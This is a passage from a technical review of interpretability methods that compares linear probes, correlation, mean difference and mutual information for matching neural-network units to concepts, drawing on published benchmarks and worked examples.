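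McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, use this idea to interpret linear probes of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Probe accuracy for whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose through the network, so later layers seem to have made this information easier to extract, as in Alain and Bengio's experiments. Accuracy for an overall measure of threats peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues point out that later layers may have discarded this information or encoded it nonlinearly, possibilities that a linear probe cannot distinguish.

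The main objection to usable information is that the analyst has to choose V, the family of functions used for prediction. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice should follow from the research question. An unrestricted family suits testing whether a label is predictable at all, but testing what later parts of a network can use calls for functions like those that these parts compute. On this view, Pimentel and colleagues are right about how to estimate total information, but total information is rarely what people want to know about a layer.

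The definition also leaves out the amount of data, because it assumes that the analyst can find the best function in V. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is simple enough, estimates become reliable as the sample grows, but small samples remain a problem. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore measure how much a probe can extract after training on a given number of examples. Their score can be negative. Suppose two on-off variables are independent and balanced, but a probe initially expects them to match with probability two-thirds. Seeing one variable then makes its predictions of the other worse, giving a score of about −0.08 bits. In experiments with very little data, BERT's representations made less information available than a much simpler baseline, because the probes overfitted. As the amount of data grows, the score approaches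 the usable information for the probe's family of functions.

Restricting V to linear functions does not fully solve the problem of untrained networks either. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear probe can read any sufficiently smooth function of the input from a wide enough layer of random nonlinear features. In the paper's simulation, the inputs depended on two hidden numbers, and a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from a network with random weights and about 100 units.

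They then reversed the regression and measured the share of the variance in the activations that the two numbers could linearly explain. In networks with 1,024 units, the share was about 20% with random weights, 78% after ordinary training, and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights. The linear probe scored close to 1 on all three networks despite these differences.

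## Tests on units whose concept is known

To judge whether an affinity score picks out the right units or concepts, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. They can train chosen units to follow a concept, or use units whose role is fixed by the network's design, such as the output unit for "beagle" in an image classifier. They can also generate artificial data from concepts they choose.

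### Planted units

Sellam and colleagues planted a concept in a recurrent network of 16 units. The network learned to predict the next character in strings such as "0(1(2((44))))", where digits give the current depth of nesting, up to 4. They chose four units and added a term to the training loss that pushed the outputs of these units towards a hypothesis function h:

total loss = w · (distance of the four units from h) + (1 − w) · (prediction loss)

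By default, w was 0.5. They then fitted a logistic-regression probe with an L1 penalty and selected the units with coefficients above 15.

A probe that works well may still not select all four planted units, because one unit may be enough for a simple concept and an L1 penalty tends to drop redundant units. Sellam and colleagues therefore checked the selected units by changing the input. They kept a string the same up to a certain position and replaced the next symbol, once with a symbol that left the label at that position unchanged (the baseline) and once with a symbol that changed it (the treatment). If the concept is "conjunction", replacing "and" with "or" is a baseline and replacing it with "chicken" is a treatment. Units that follow the concept should react much more to the treatment.

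The silhouette score measures how well the two sets of reactions separate. Each change in activation has an average distance a from the other changes of the same kind and an average distance b from changes of the other kind. Its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so if a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, it scores 0.8. The silhouette score is the average over all changes, and it is about 0 if the two sets overlap completely.

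The first concept was "parenthesis". The baseline swapped one kind of parenthesis for the other, and the treatment replaced the parenthesis with a digit. The selected units reacted differently to the baseline and the treatment, and they had higher silhouette scores than an equal number of random units for every value of w.

Two concepts based on nesting failed the check. One was the current nesting level, which Sellam and colleagues describe as nearly identical to the network's own task. Predicting which digit can come next requires the nesting level, so random units probably carry information about it too, making the selected units hard to distinguish from them.

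The other concept was "the nesting level is 4". The digit 4 occurs only at that level, so a unit that recognizes the character matches the label almost as well as one that tracks depth. The baseline replaced the 4 with another digit, and the treatment replaced it with an opening parenthesis. A unit that detects the character should react to both changes, since both remove the 4. The selected units did not distinguish between them, and Sellam and colleagues conclude that the units had probably learned the character. Correlation and mutual information could lead to the same mistake, because the character and the level nearly coincide in ordinary strings. The check is imperfect because a 2 at level 4 breaks the grammar, and the network may react unpredictably to strings unlike any in its training data.

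Sellam and colleagues applied only the probe, so their experiment cannot be used to rank the three families of measures. Correlation might well have found the parenthesis units too, since the extra loss pushed each planted unit individually towards the label.

### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures. They showed that nearly all the evaluation methods in 19 earlier studies compute a score from a list of activations and a list of concept labels. One such method asks people whether the images that most activate a unit show a dog. This gives the share of the unit's most activating inputs that have the label. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share recall because they treat the activation as the truth and the label as the prediction. For a probe, which predicts the label from the activations, it would be precision.

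Both tests start with concept labels that fit a unit and then corrupt them. The missing-labels test removes each positive label with probability one half. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test keeps the positive labels and gives each input without the concept a false positive label with probability p/(1 − p), where p is the fraction of inputs with the concept. This roughly doubles the number of positive labels and imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

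Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units whose score dropped by more than 0.001. A measure passes if the score drops by that much for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

The simulated units output 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, with prevalences from about 50% down to 0.01%. The real units came from eight settings:

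- output units and hidden units of classifiers for objects and for places (four settings)
- units trained to report attributes of birds, such as wing colour
- the outputs of linear probes for the same bird attributes
- output units for 500 common tokens in a small and a large version of the language model GPT-2 (two settings)

The table gives the percentage of units whose score dropped, for 13 of the 18 measures. Inverse AUC is the probability that a random input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random input without it.

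| Measure | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| AUPRC | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| F1 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Intersection over union | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99 | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 96 | 100 | 59 | 100 |
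| Mean difference | 60 | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| Inverse AUC | 53 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 46 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Spearman's correlation | 64 | 67 | 49 | 44 |

Only the first five passed. Inverse AUPRC narrowly missed, with 89.5% in the last column, because it failed on simulated concepts present in half of the inputs. Weighted pointwise mutual information passed or failed depending on its settings, such as the weight λ. The results do not depend on the damage to the labels being random. When Oikarinen and colleagues used real subclasses and superclasses of objects instead, the same measures stayed above 90%.

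Some results are weaker than the averages suggest. For output units of the place classifier, F1 and intersection over union dropped for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test. Correlation dropped for at least 97% of units in both tests in every setting. The true concepts of the hidden units were unknown, so Oikarinen and colleagues took the label with the highest intersection over union as the correct one, which biases the hidden-unit results towards intersection over union and F1.

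Most failures come from rare concepts. For a simulated unit, removing half of the labels lowers accuracy by p/2, and doubling them lowers it by p. At a prevalence of 0.1%, these drops are only 0.0005 and 0.001, because nearly all inputs have neither the concept nor any activity and so still count as correct. Correlation behaves differently. It starts at 1 and falls to

√((1 − p)/(2 − p)) with missing labels and √((1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p)) with extra labels

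Both are about 0.71 for any rare concept. The mean difference hardly drops when a label is too narrow. It passed the missing-labels test on about 95% of the bird units but on at most 50% of units in every other setting. Each bird attribute was present in at least 5% of images, whereas each object class made up only 0.1%.

Spearman's correlation may fail partly because of how ties are handled. The simulated activations and labels take only two values, so if tied values share their average rank, as is usual, Spearman's correlation equals Pearson's and would pass. The published drops fit arbitrary tie-breaking better. At a prevalence of 10%, removing half of the labels should lower the rescaled score by 0.156 with shared ranks and by about 0.068 with random tie-breaking, and the published drop is 0.069.

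### Sampling and incomplete labels

The choice of inputs can make a good measure fail. In 2023, Bills and colleagues scored descriptions of language-model neurons on a mix of highly activating and random inputs to reduce labelling. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this "top-and-random" sampling with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. With these samples, correlation dropped for only 60% of real units in the extra-labels test.

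Suppose a simulated unit's concept is present in 0.2% of inputs. Doubling the labels puts a false label on about 0.2% of the other inputs, so there is a 95% chance that none of the 25 random inputs has a false label. The 25 top inputs all have correct labels, so the score usually does not change. Oikarinen and colleagues note that weighting the sampled inputs can correct the bias. The random part of the sample must still be large enough to include some false labels.

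Sometimes it helps if a measure is insensitive to missing labels. CoSy, a benchmark for descriptions of units in vision models, generates pictures of the described concept and compares a unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. Some of the photographs also show the concept but are not labeled with it, and a measure sensitive to missing labels would penalize a correct description for this. CoSy uses inverse AUC and the mean difference, and *LINE* (2026), which presents a newer method for describing units, still relies on these two scores. However, these scores cannot reliably distinguish a correct description from one that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated inputs to measure precision and natural ones to measure recall, then combining the two into F1.

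The 18 measures did not include ordinary mutual information, but it is easy to calculate for a simulated unit. The table assumes that the concept is present in one input in a thousand.

| Label | Mutual information | Divided by the label's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0114 bits | 1 |
| Half of the labels missing | 0.0052 bits | 0.84 |
| Twice as many labels | 0.0094 bits | 0.45 |

Raw and normalized mutual information are both highest for the correct label. The raw score drops more for narrow labels, and the normalized score drops more for wide ones. For a concept present in one input in ten thousand, the raw score for the correct label is 0.0015 bits and both drops are smaller than 0.001, so raw mutual information would fail the test as Oikarinen and colleagues define it, while the normalized score would pass.

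### Matching units with their concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure matches units with their known concepts. They scored every pair of unit and label. With 1,000 output units and 1,000 classes, for example, there are a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. They sorted the pairs by score and computed the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the correct ones. Random scores give an area close to 0 because so few pairs are correct. They chose thresholds and other settings on 5% of the units and tested on the rest.

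This is harder than ranking units for one concept or concepts for one unit, because all pairs are in the same list. A measure could rank the right label first for every unit and still do badly if wrong labels for some units score higher than the right labels for others.

The paper gives the number of settings as ten, eight and four in different places, but its averages match the detailed results for ten settings. The table shows four of these ten and the average of all ten.

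| Measure | Object classes | Classes and superclasses | Bird attributes, trained units | Bird attributes, probe outputs | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.468 | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.899 | 0.407 | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.671 | 0.298 | 0.841 |
| F1 and intersection over union | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.639 | 0.279 | 0.814 |
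| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 0.999 | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.209 | 0.800 |
| Mean difference | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.776 | 0.243 | 0.695 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.130 | 0.690 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.085 |

Nearly every measure succeeds when the concepts are separate object classes. Adding 400 superclasses, with a unit for each, makes the task much harder for some measures. The mean difference gives a unit for "dog" a high score with "beagle", because the label is too narrow. Inverse AUPRC probably makes the opposite error and gives a unit for "beagle" a high score with "dog". The unit is likely to respond more to other dogs than to cars, so the order of its activations also fits "dog" well.

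The overall average for the mean difference therefore depends heavily on the two settings that include superclasses. Over the other eight, the mean difference averages 0.83, against 0.89 for correlation. When no concept contains another, the mean difference falls short of correlation by much less than the overall averages suggest.

Correlation's lead also depends on the quality of the labels. In three of the ten settings, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the human labels with graded ones from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. AUPRC came first in all three, ahead of correlation. Spearman's correlation scored between 0.005 and 0.121 in these settings. Graded labels should rarely tie, so tie-breaking can't be the main reason for these poor results.

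Every unit in this test had been trained to detect its concept. Most were output units for classes or tokens, and the rest were the bird units and the probe outputs. Oikarinen and colleagues converted the units' activations into probabilities with a final function before scoring them. A good detector of a rare class then stays near 0 on most inputs, which suits Pearson's correlation. Hidden units can have much denser activations, which limits how high the correlation can be for rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on these results for such units.

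Oikarinen and colleagues didn't compare correlation with probes either. They treated a probe's output as one more unit to describe, and did not test whether a probe's coefficients identify the right units.

### Planted concepts

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether a probe's accuracy reflects how well a group of units matches known concepts. He generated activations by adding together a few of 16,384 known directions at a time, then trained 35 sparse autoencoders, each with 4,096 features, on the activations alone. For each autoencoder, he matched the learned directions with the true ones and compared their average cosine similarity with the accuracy of k-sparse logistic probes on tasks such as detecting one planted feature or a combination of two or three.

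Autoencoders that recovered the true directions better usually got higher probe scores. For combinations of features common enough for the autoencoders to learn, the rank correlation was 0.48 with one feature in the probe, 0.68 with four and 0.87 with 16. For single features, it was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.49 at the same three probe sizes. The 0.49 is probably low because the 16-feature probes were already more than 99% accurate for almost every autoencoder, although the average similarity to the true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. A probe can combine imperfect features into an accurate detector, so a high group score does not mean that any single unit matches the concept.

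*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that in language models, the output of a logistic probe usually correlated more strongly with known properties of generated sentences than the best single unit did.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) compared probes with marginal R², a correlation-based score, for ranking concepts for a whole layer. They used networks trained on simulated images of coloured shapes. Because they generated the images from a known causal graph, they could change one concept at a time and measure how much of a layer's variance it caused. Marginal R² is the share of the layer's variance that a concept explains when considered alone. For a single unit, this is the squared correlation.

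Of 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the networks' activations, but most of these could be correlated with a concept that did. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to irrelevant concepts rose 8- to 12-fold for the probe and 8- to 16-fold for marginal R². Both methods make this error because they consider one concept at a time. If a unit follows concept A exactly, and concept B has a correlation of 0.6 with A, then B alone explains 36% of the unit's variance. A probe for B can also use the unit to predict B better than chance.

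The paper's own method, ICON, considers all the concepts together and assigns any variance that several share to the strongest contributor. The importance it gave to irrelevant concepts rose by at most 20%. Two layers before the output, its total error was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 for marginal R², the best of the seven alternatives at that layer. The simulation suits this rule because most of the correlated concepts had no influence. If two correlated concepts both influenced a layer, ICON could give too much credit to the stronger one.

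## Comparisons on trained models

Nobody knows which concept, if any, a hidden unit in an ordinary trained model corresponds to, so researchers cannot directly check a measure's ranking of the units. They can instead train a small probe on each measure's top-ranked units and compare the probes' accuracy, or count how many top-ranked units two measures share.

### Choosing neurons for a small probe

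In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared several measures on seven language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had labels for more than 100 concepts, including parts of speech, programming languages, LaTeX notation, two-word terms such as "social security", and people's occupations. For each model, layer and concept, they ranked neurons by each measure, trained a new logistic-regression probe on the top k, and calculated its F1 on held-out text. The table gives each measure's running time and its F1 in the best layer, averaged over models and concepts.

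| Neurons chosen by | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of an L1-penalized probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
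| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The F-statistic compares the variance between the class averages with the variance within the classes. For a binary label and n inputs,

F = (n − 2) · r² / (1 − r²)

so ranking neurons by F gives the same order as ranking them by the absolute value of their correlation. The F-statistic row therefore shows how well correlation does, and it matches the mean difference to within 0.001 at every k. So dividing the mean difference by each neuron's spread made practically no difference here.

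Mutual information did slightly worse at every k. The test puts it at a disadvantage, because mutual information can favour neurons, like the earlier SELECT unit, that the linear probe applied afterwards cannot use.

Choosing neurons by L1 weight gave the worst single neuron, probably because a weight in a large probe reflects how a neuron works together with the others. From k = 3 on, this method did better than all the per-unit scores, and five neurons chosen by L1 weight were as good as eight chosen by mean difference, probably because per-unit scores pick redundant neurons. At k = 6, L1 selection overtook optimal sparse probing, which considered only 50 neurons per layer and often ran out of time.

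The methods' scores never differ by more than 0.02, whereas neurons chosen at random score 0.13 to 0.26 lower. One likely reason the methods score so similarly is that they all selected from the same shortlist, the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest mean differences. This shortlist contains half of a layer in the smallest model and a sixteenth in the largest. It leaves out neurons that only cancel noise, and neurons whose spread changes with the concept while their average stays the same. Within the shortlist, other measures barely improve on the mean difference, but they might find better neurons outside it.

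The shortlist may also explain why random neurons do so well. A probe that always predicted "present" would have an average F1 of about 0.33 on these data sets, but a probe on one random neuron scored 0.57. If the random neurons came from the shortlist too, they already had some relation to the concept. Taking the best layer for each concept raises the score further.

The averages also provide little information about concepts that involve many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that small probes did poorly at telling true statements from false ones. Accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. In a separate experiment, they used iterative pruning to shrink probes from 256 neurons to one, but they did not include this method in the comparison of measures.

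### Concepts that occur together

In December 2025, Mueller and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with correlated concepts. They generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could correlate concepts by sampling some combinations more often, for example by making positive sentiment more common in sentences about science. They ranked units in the smallest Pythia model by mean difference and by L1 weight, then scored the resulting probes by the correlation between output and label. The concepts were independent in the test sentences.

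L1 weights selected better units at low k, but the mean difference generally overtook them between k = 5 and k = 10. The 2023 result was the reverse, with the mean difference ahead at k = 1 and k = 2 and L1 weights ahead from k = 3.

When concepts are correlated, the mean difference can rank the wrong unit first, which may explain why L1 weights did better at first. Suppose "science" and "positive" each apply to half of the training sentences and have a correlation of 0.5. One unit outputs 1 for science and 0 otherwise, and another outputs 3 for positive sentences and 0 otherwise. The sentiment unit has a mean difference of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for science, compared with 1 for the science unit, so it ranks first for science. In test sentences where the concepts are uncorrelated, the sentiment unit is useless for detecting science. A probe on both units with a weak penalty puts nearly all its weight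 on the science unit, which predicts the label perfectly.

The mean difference's better performance at higher k is harder to explain. Perhaps the L1 penalty drops near-duplicates and leaves only weak units after the first few, while the mean difference keeps adding duplicates that together reduce noise. The two experiments also used different text, models and scores, and may not have ranked the same kind of unit. Mueller and colleagues describe the units as neurons in one appendix, but write in another that they trained their sparse probes on autoencoder features. Most of their probes on autoencoder features needed about ten features before scores levelled off, so the choice of method matters in this range of k.

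### How much the rankings overlap

Probe accuracy tends to favour rankings that come from probes, so Fan, Dalvi and colleagues used agreement between methods in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, assuming that a neuron is more likely to be informative if several methods select it. They compared six methods on three language models with 768 neurons per layer. The methods were mean difference, intersection over union, probes with L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties, and the Gaussian greedy search described earlier. The Gaussian search is the closest of these to mutual information, and correlation was not among them.

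For each pair of methods, they measured the overlap between the two lists of top 10, 30 or 50 neurons by dividing the number of neurons in both lists by the number in at least one. The table gives each method's average overlap with the others for parts of speech in BERT. It also gives the accuracy of an unpenalized linear probe on the method's top 30 neurons, where they reported it.

| Method | Average overlap | Probe accuracy |
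|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.27 | 92% |
| Elastic-net probe | 0.26 | – |
| L1 probe | 0.24 | 93% |
| L2 probe | 0.18 | 95% |
| Intersection over union | 0.16 | 91% |
| Gaussian search | 0.09 | – |
| Random choice | 0.02 | 81% |

An overlap of 0.27 means that two lists of 30 have about 13 neurons in common, compared with about one for random lists. Only the closest pairs of methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, although Fan and colleagues report this in their summary as true of the methods in general. In BERT's first layer, the mean difference shared 66% with the elastic net and 55% with the L1 probe. The L2 probe never shared more than 29% with any other method. The mean difference and intersection over union shared at most 30%, although both are simple per-unit scores.

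Fan and colleagues find it notable that the mean difference agrees so well with L1-type probes despite their different methods. In fact, the two are mathematically related. Suppose all of a probe's weights are zero and its bias is set so that it predicts the prevalence p for every input. If the weight of unit j moves away from zero, the average loss initially falls at a rate equal to the size of the covariance between the unit and the label, which is p(1 − p)·|m1 − m0|. The L1 penalty rises at a rate of λ1. So no weight leaves zero unless, for at least one unit,

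p(1 − p) · |m1 − m0| > λ1

If the analyst trains the probe on raw activations, starting with a very strong penalty and gradually weakening it, the first unit to enter the probe is the one with the largest mean difference. Later units enter according to how well they explain what the probe still gets wrong, so the order of entry gradually diverges from the ranking by mean difference. If the analyst standardizes the activations first, the unit with the strongest correlation enters first.

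Agreement is also a questionable test of quality. Three of the six methods are the same probe with different penalties, so their shared choices can dominate the consensus. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could have this effect. A method that looks for neurons that complement each other will also pick some that per-unit scores miss, which lowers its agreement score. The Gaussian search agreed least with the others, yet small linear probes did well on its neurons in Antverg and Belinkov's tests. Likewise, the L2 probe had the highest accuracy in the table but only a modest overlap with other methods. Its neurons predict the label well as a group, but most are not the ones other methods rank highest.

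Agreement also depends on the layer. Fan and colleagues combined the rankings into one list that gives more points to highly ranked neurons, and measured each method's overlap with it. Between the sixth and last layers of BERT, this overlap fell from 0.55 to 0.40 for the L1 probe, but only to 0.52 for the mean difference. They attribute the drop to highly correlated neurons in the last layer, since selection among such neurons under an L1 penalty is partly random.

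Correlation and mutual information agreed closely in an earlier study on a different task. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and matched units in one copy with similar units in another. They mostly used correlation because it is faster to compute, then repeated the matching with mutual information. In the 96-channel first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same.

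This agreement is what one would expect for units that compute nearly the same thing. If two activations have a joint Gaussian distribution, their mutual information is

I = −½ · log2(1 − r²)

which always rises with the strength of the correlation, from 1.2 bits at r = 0.9 to 2.8 bits at r = 0.99. The best-matched pairs come close to a straight-line relation, so both measures rank them highly. Li and colleagues compared units with units and had no concept labels. A unit's relation to a yes-or-no label can take forms that correlation misses.

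### A search for single-concept neurons

In January 2026, Knauer and Rodner used mutual information to look for "grandmother cells", neurons that respond to only one concept. They studied TabPFN, a model with 12 layers of 192 neurons that makes predictions from tables of data. The tables contained emergency department records, and the concepts were diagnostic codes such as "transport accidents".

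For each concept, they ranked all N = 2,304 neurons by their mutual information with it. A neuron with rank R then gets two scores:

surprisal = −ln(R / N)

selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of its surprisals for all concepts

For each of four prediction tasks, Knauer and Rodner searched all pairs of neurons and concepts for the best balance between surprisal and selectivity. The neuron ranked first for a concept has a surprisal of 7.74, one ranked in the middle has 0.69, and the one ranked last has 0. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is 1 if it ranks last for every other concept.

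| Prediction task | Concept in the best pair | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalization | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four results are statistically significant. No pair on any task had a selectivity above 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner conclude that they did not find a true grandmother cell.

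Surprisal depends only on rank, so for every concept some neuron gets 7.74, even if no neuron is related to the concept. Surprisal also cannot produce a significant result, because the smallest possible tail probability is 1/N, and the correction for testing every pair with two scores multiplies it by 2N times the number of concepts, which always gives more than 1. Whether a result is significant therefore depends on selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

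A neuron has high selectivity only if it is unusually uninformative about the other concepts. The neuron for congenital malformations ranked fifth for that concept, and its surprisals for all the others add up to only 2.27. If all 24 broad diagnostic categories count, those surprisals average about 0.1, which corresponds to a rank in roughly the bottom tenth. The significance test assumes that a neuron's ranks for different concepts are independent, but neurons that carry information about one diagnosis may well carry information about others. The problem is worse for rare diagnoses, because with few positive cases the ranking is mostly noise, and a generally uninformative neuron can rank near the top by luck and look selective.

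Knauer and Rodner also compared their search with two probe methods that each pick one neuron per concept. One trains a probe on all neurons and picks the neuron that contributes most to the probe's predictions. The other trains a separate probe on every neuron and picks the neuron whose probe fits best. Both did worse than the search on surprisal and selectivity, the only criteria used. The search had already examined every neuron-concept pair for those two scores, so no neuron picked by a probe could have beaten it. The comparison therefore does not show which method finds the neurons that best detect a diagnosis.

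### One translation model, three analyses

Sellam and colleagues applied correlation and two kinds of probe to the same English-to-German translation model and learned something different from each. The part that reads the English sentence has two recurrent layers of 500 units. The labels marked parts of speech and seven types of phrase, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. Sellam and colleagues did not report mutual information for this model.

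Some individual units correlated with simple features such as periods and commas, and one correlated with sentence length. In an untrained model with the same architecture, no unit correlated highly with any label.

An L2-penalized probe on all 1,000 units detected much more in the trained model, including numbers, adverbs, past-tense verbs and whole phrases. On the untrained model, the probe did well on periods but poorly on almost all higher-level labels. The architecture and random weights were therefore enough for the units to collectively contain information about periods, even though no single unit correlated highly with them.

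Finally, they fitted an L1-penalized probe to each layer and counted the units with nonzero weights. In the second layer, the probe used 372 of the 500 units for verbs, 62 for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", and 9 for punctuation such as periods. The first-layer probe had higher F1 scores and used more units for most labels.

These counts suggest that the model spreads verbs over many units and concentrates punctuation in a few, but they also depend on how common each concept is. By the rule above, a unit can be the first to enter an L1 probe only if p(1 − p) times its mean difference exceeds the penalty. If verbs make up 15% of words and conjunctions 3%, a unit needs a mean difference 4.4 times as large to enter the probe for conjunctions as to enter the one for verbs. Frequency may therefore explain part of the gap between 372 units for verbs and 62 for conjunctions. It cannot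 easily explain the gap between 62 for conjunctions and 9 for periods, because the two are about equally common in English. The counts may also depend on a cut-off, because DeepBase by default trains its probes by gradient descent, which rarely brings a weight to exactly zero.

### Running time

The published running times appear to conflict. Gurnee and colleagues compared methods of choosing neurons for a probe, and the time they report for choosing neurons at random is mostly the time needed to fit the final probe. Subtracting that time from the others leaves about 0.04 seconds for ranking neurons by mean difference, 0.05 for the F-statistic, 7.5 for L1 weights, 32 for mutual information and 53 for optimal sparse probing, so the mean difference and F-statistic were more than 100 times as fast as the L1-penalized probe. But when Sellam and colleagues tested DeepBase, scoring units by correlation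 took much longer than fitting probes.

The conflict comes from the number of labels and from how the software computed each measure. The standard DeepBase test used 512 units, 190 labels and 890,880 characters of SQL. The system calculated a correlation for each of the 97,280 pairs of units and labels on the CPU, but trained the merged probes for all 190 labels together on a GPU. Correlation is not inherently slow, because a single matrix multiplication could produce all the correlations. This takes about 87 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds.

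Obtaining the activations and labels often takes longer than computing the measures. For the translation model, DeepBase took 55 minutes to test how well a probe could predict parts of speech. Extracting activations took 38 of those minutes, and training the probe on the stored activations took 7. Older scripts by Belinkov and colleagues took 70 minutes for the same analysis of a similar model, because they reran the whole translation model on each of at least 35 passes through the data. In the SQL tests, the slow parser that produced the labels could take up much of the time. Storing its output made the probe analysis 12 times as fast on average and the correlation analysis 1.9 times as fast.

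Once the activations and labels are on disk, an analyst can add the mean difference and correlation with almost no extra computation. Estimating mutual information by nearest neighbours is slow for thousands of units. Binning is faster because it needs only one sort per unit and a table of counts for each label.

### Good rankings, poor labels

In the 2023 comparison, the mean difference worked as well as correlation for choosing neurons for a concept. It did much worse than correlation when Oikarinen and colleagues matched units with their known concepts in data that included both classes and superclasses. These results are compatible because errors in a label affect all units similarly when an analyst ranks units for one concept, but the score has to detect those errors when the analyst compares labels for one unit.

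The mean difference hardly detects labels that are too narrow, as the earlier example of a unit for pets showed. In general, if a unit outputs 1 on a share π of the inputs and 0 on the rest, and a label covers only a fraction f of the inputs that activate it, then

m1 − m0 = (1 − π) / (1 − fπ)

If a label covers only inputs that activate the unit, its mean difference can never fall below 1 − π, where π is the fraction of all inputs that activate the unit. For a unit active on 5% of inputs, even a label that covers only one in a thousand of those inputs gets a mean difference of 0.95, compared with 1 for the correct label.

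A small variation in the unit's response can then put the wrong label first. For example, suppose the unit responds to all pets, which appear in 5% of pictures, and a tenth of the pets are beagles. The unit's activation is 1.2 on beagles, 1 on other pets and 0 elsewhere.

| Label | Mean difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Beagle | 1.15 | 0.37 |

The mean difference is larger for "beagle" than for "pet", although nine-tenths of the pictures that activate the unit show other pets. The correlation is higher for "pet" because a label must account for most of the unit's variation to correlate strongly with it.

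A high F1 can give the same false impression if the data set contains too few of the other things that activate a unit. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that distinguished the titles of scientific papers from a sample of other words in the papers with an F1 above 0.95. But in the full text, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section titles, so "paper title" was too narrow a label for the neuron.

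Looking only at the strongest activations can be just as misleading. Another neuron, in the smallest Pythia model, responded to "prime factors" and to many unrelated word sequences. In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". An analyst who saw only those examples would probably have concluded that it detected a few German words.

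## Controls for chance, memorization and confounded data

A unit or a probe can score highly even if the network has learned nothing about the concept. Per-unit measures produce false positives mainly because analysts test so many pairs of units and concepts. Probes produce them because they have enough weights to memorize labels. Units and probes can also score well by tracking something else that tends to occur with the concept in the data.

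Neuroscientists demonstrated the problem of chance correlations in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found small regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a BERT model with random weights. It uses 300 sentences to correlate combinations of units in each layer with whether a film review is positive, and some of the correlations are statistically significant.

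### Many pairs, few real relations

A p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the unit and concept are unrelated. Suppose an analyst tests 1,024 units against 190 concepts, which gives 194,560 pairs, as many as in the largest DeepBase speed tests. If no unit is related to any concept, about 9,728 pairs will still have p < 0.05.

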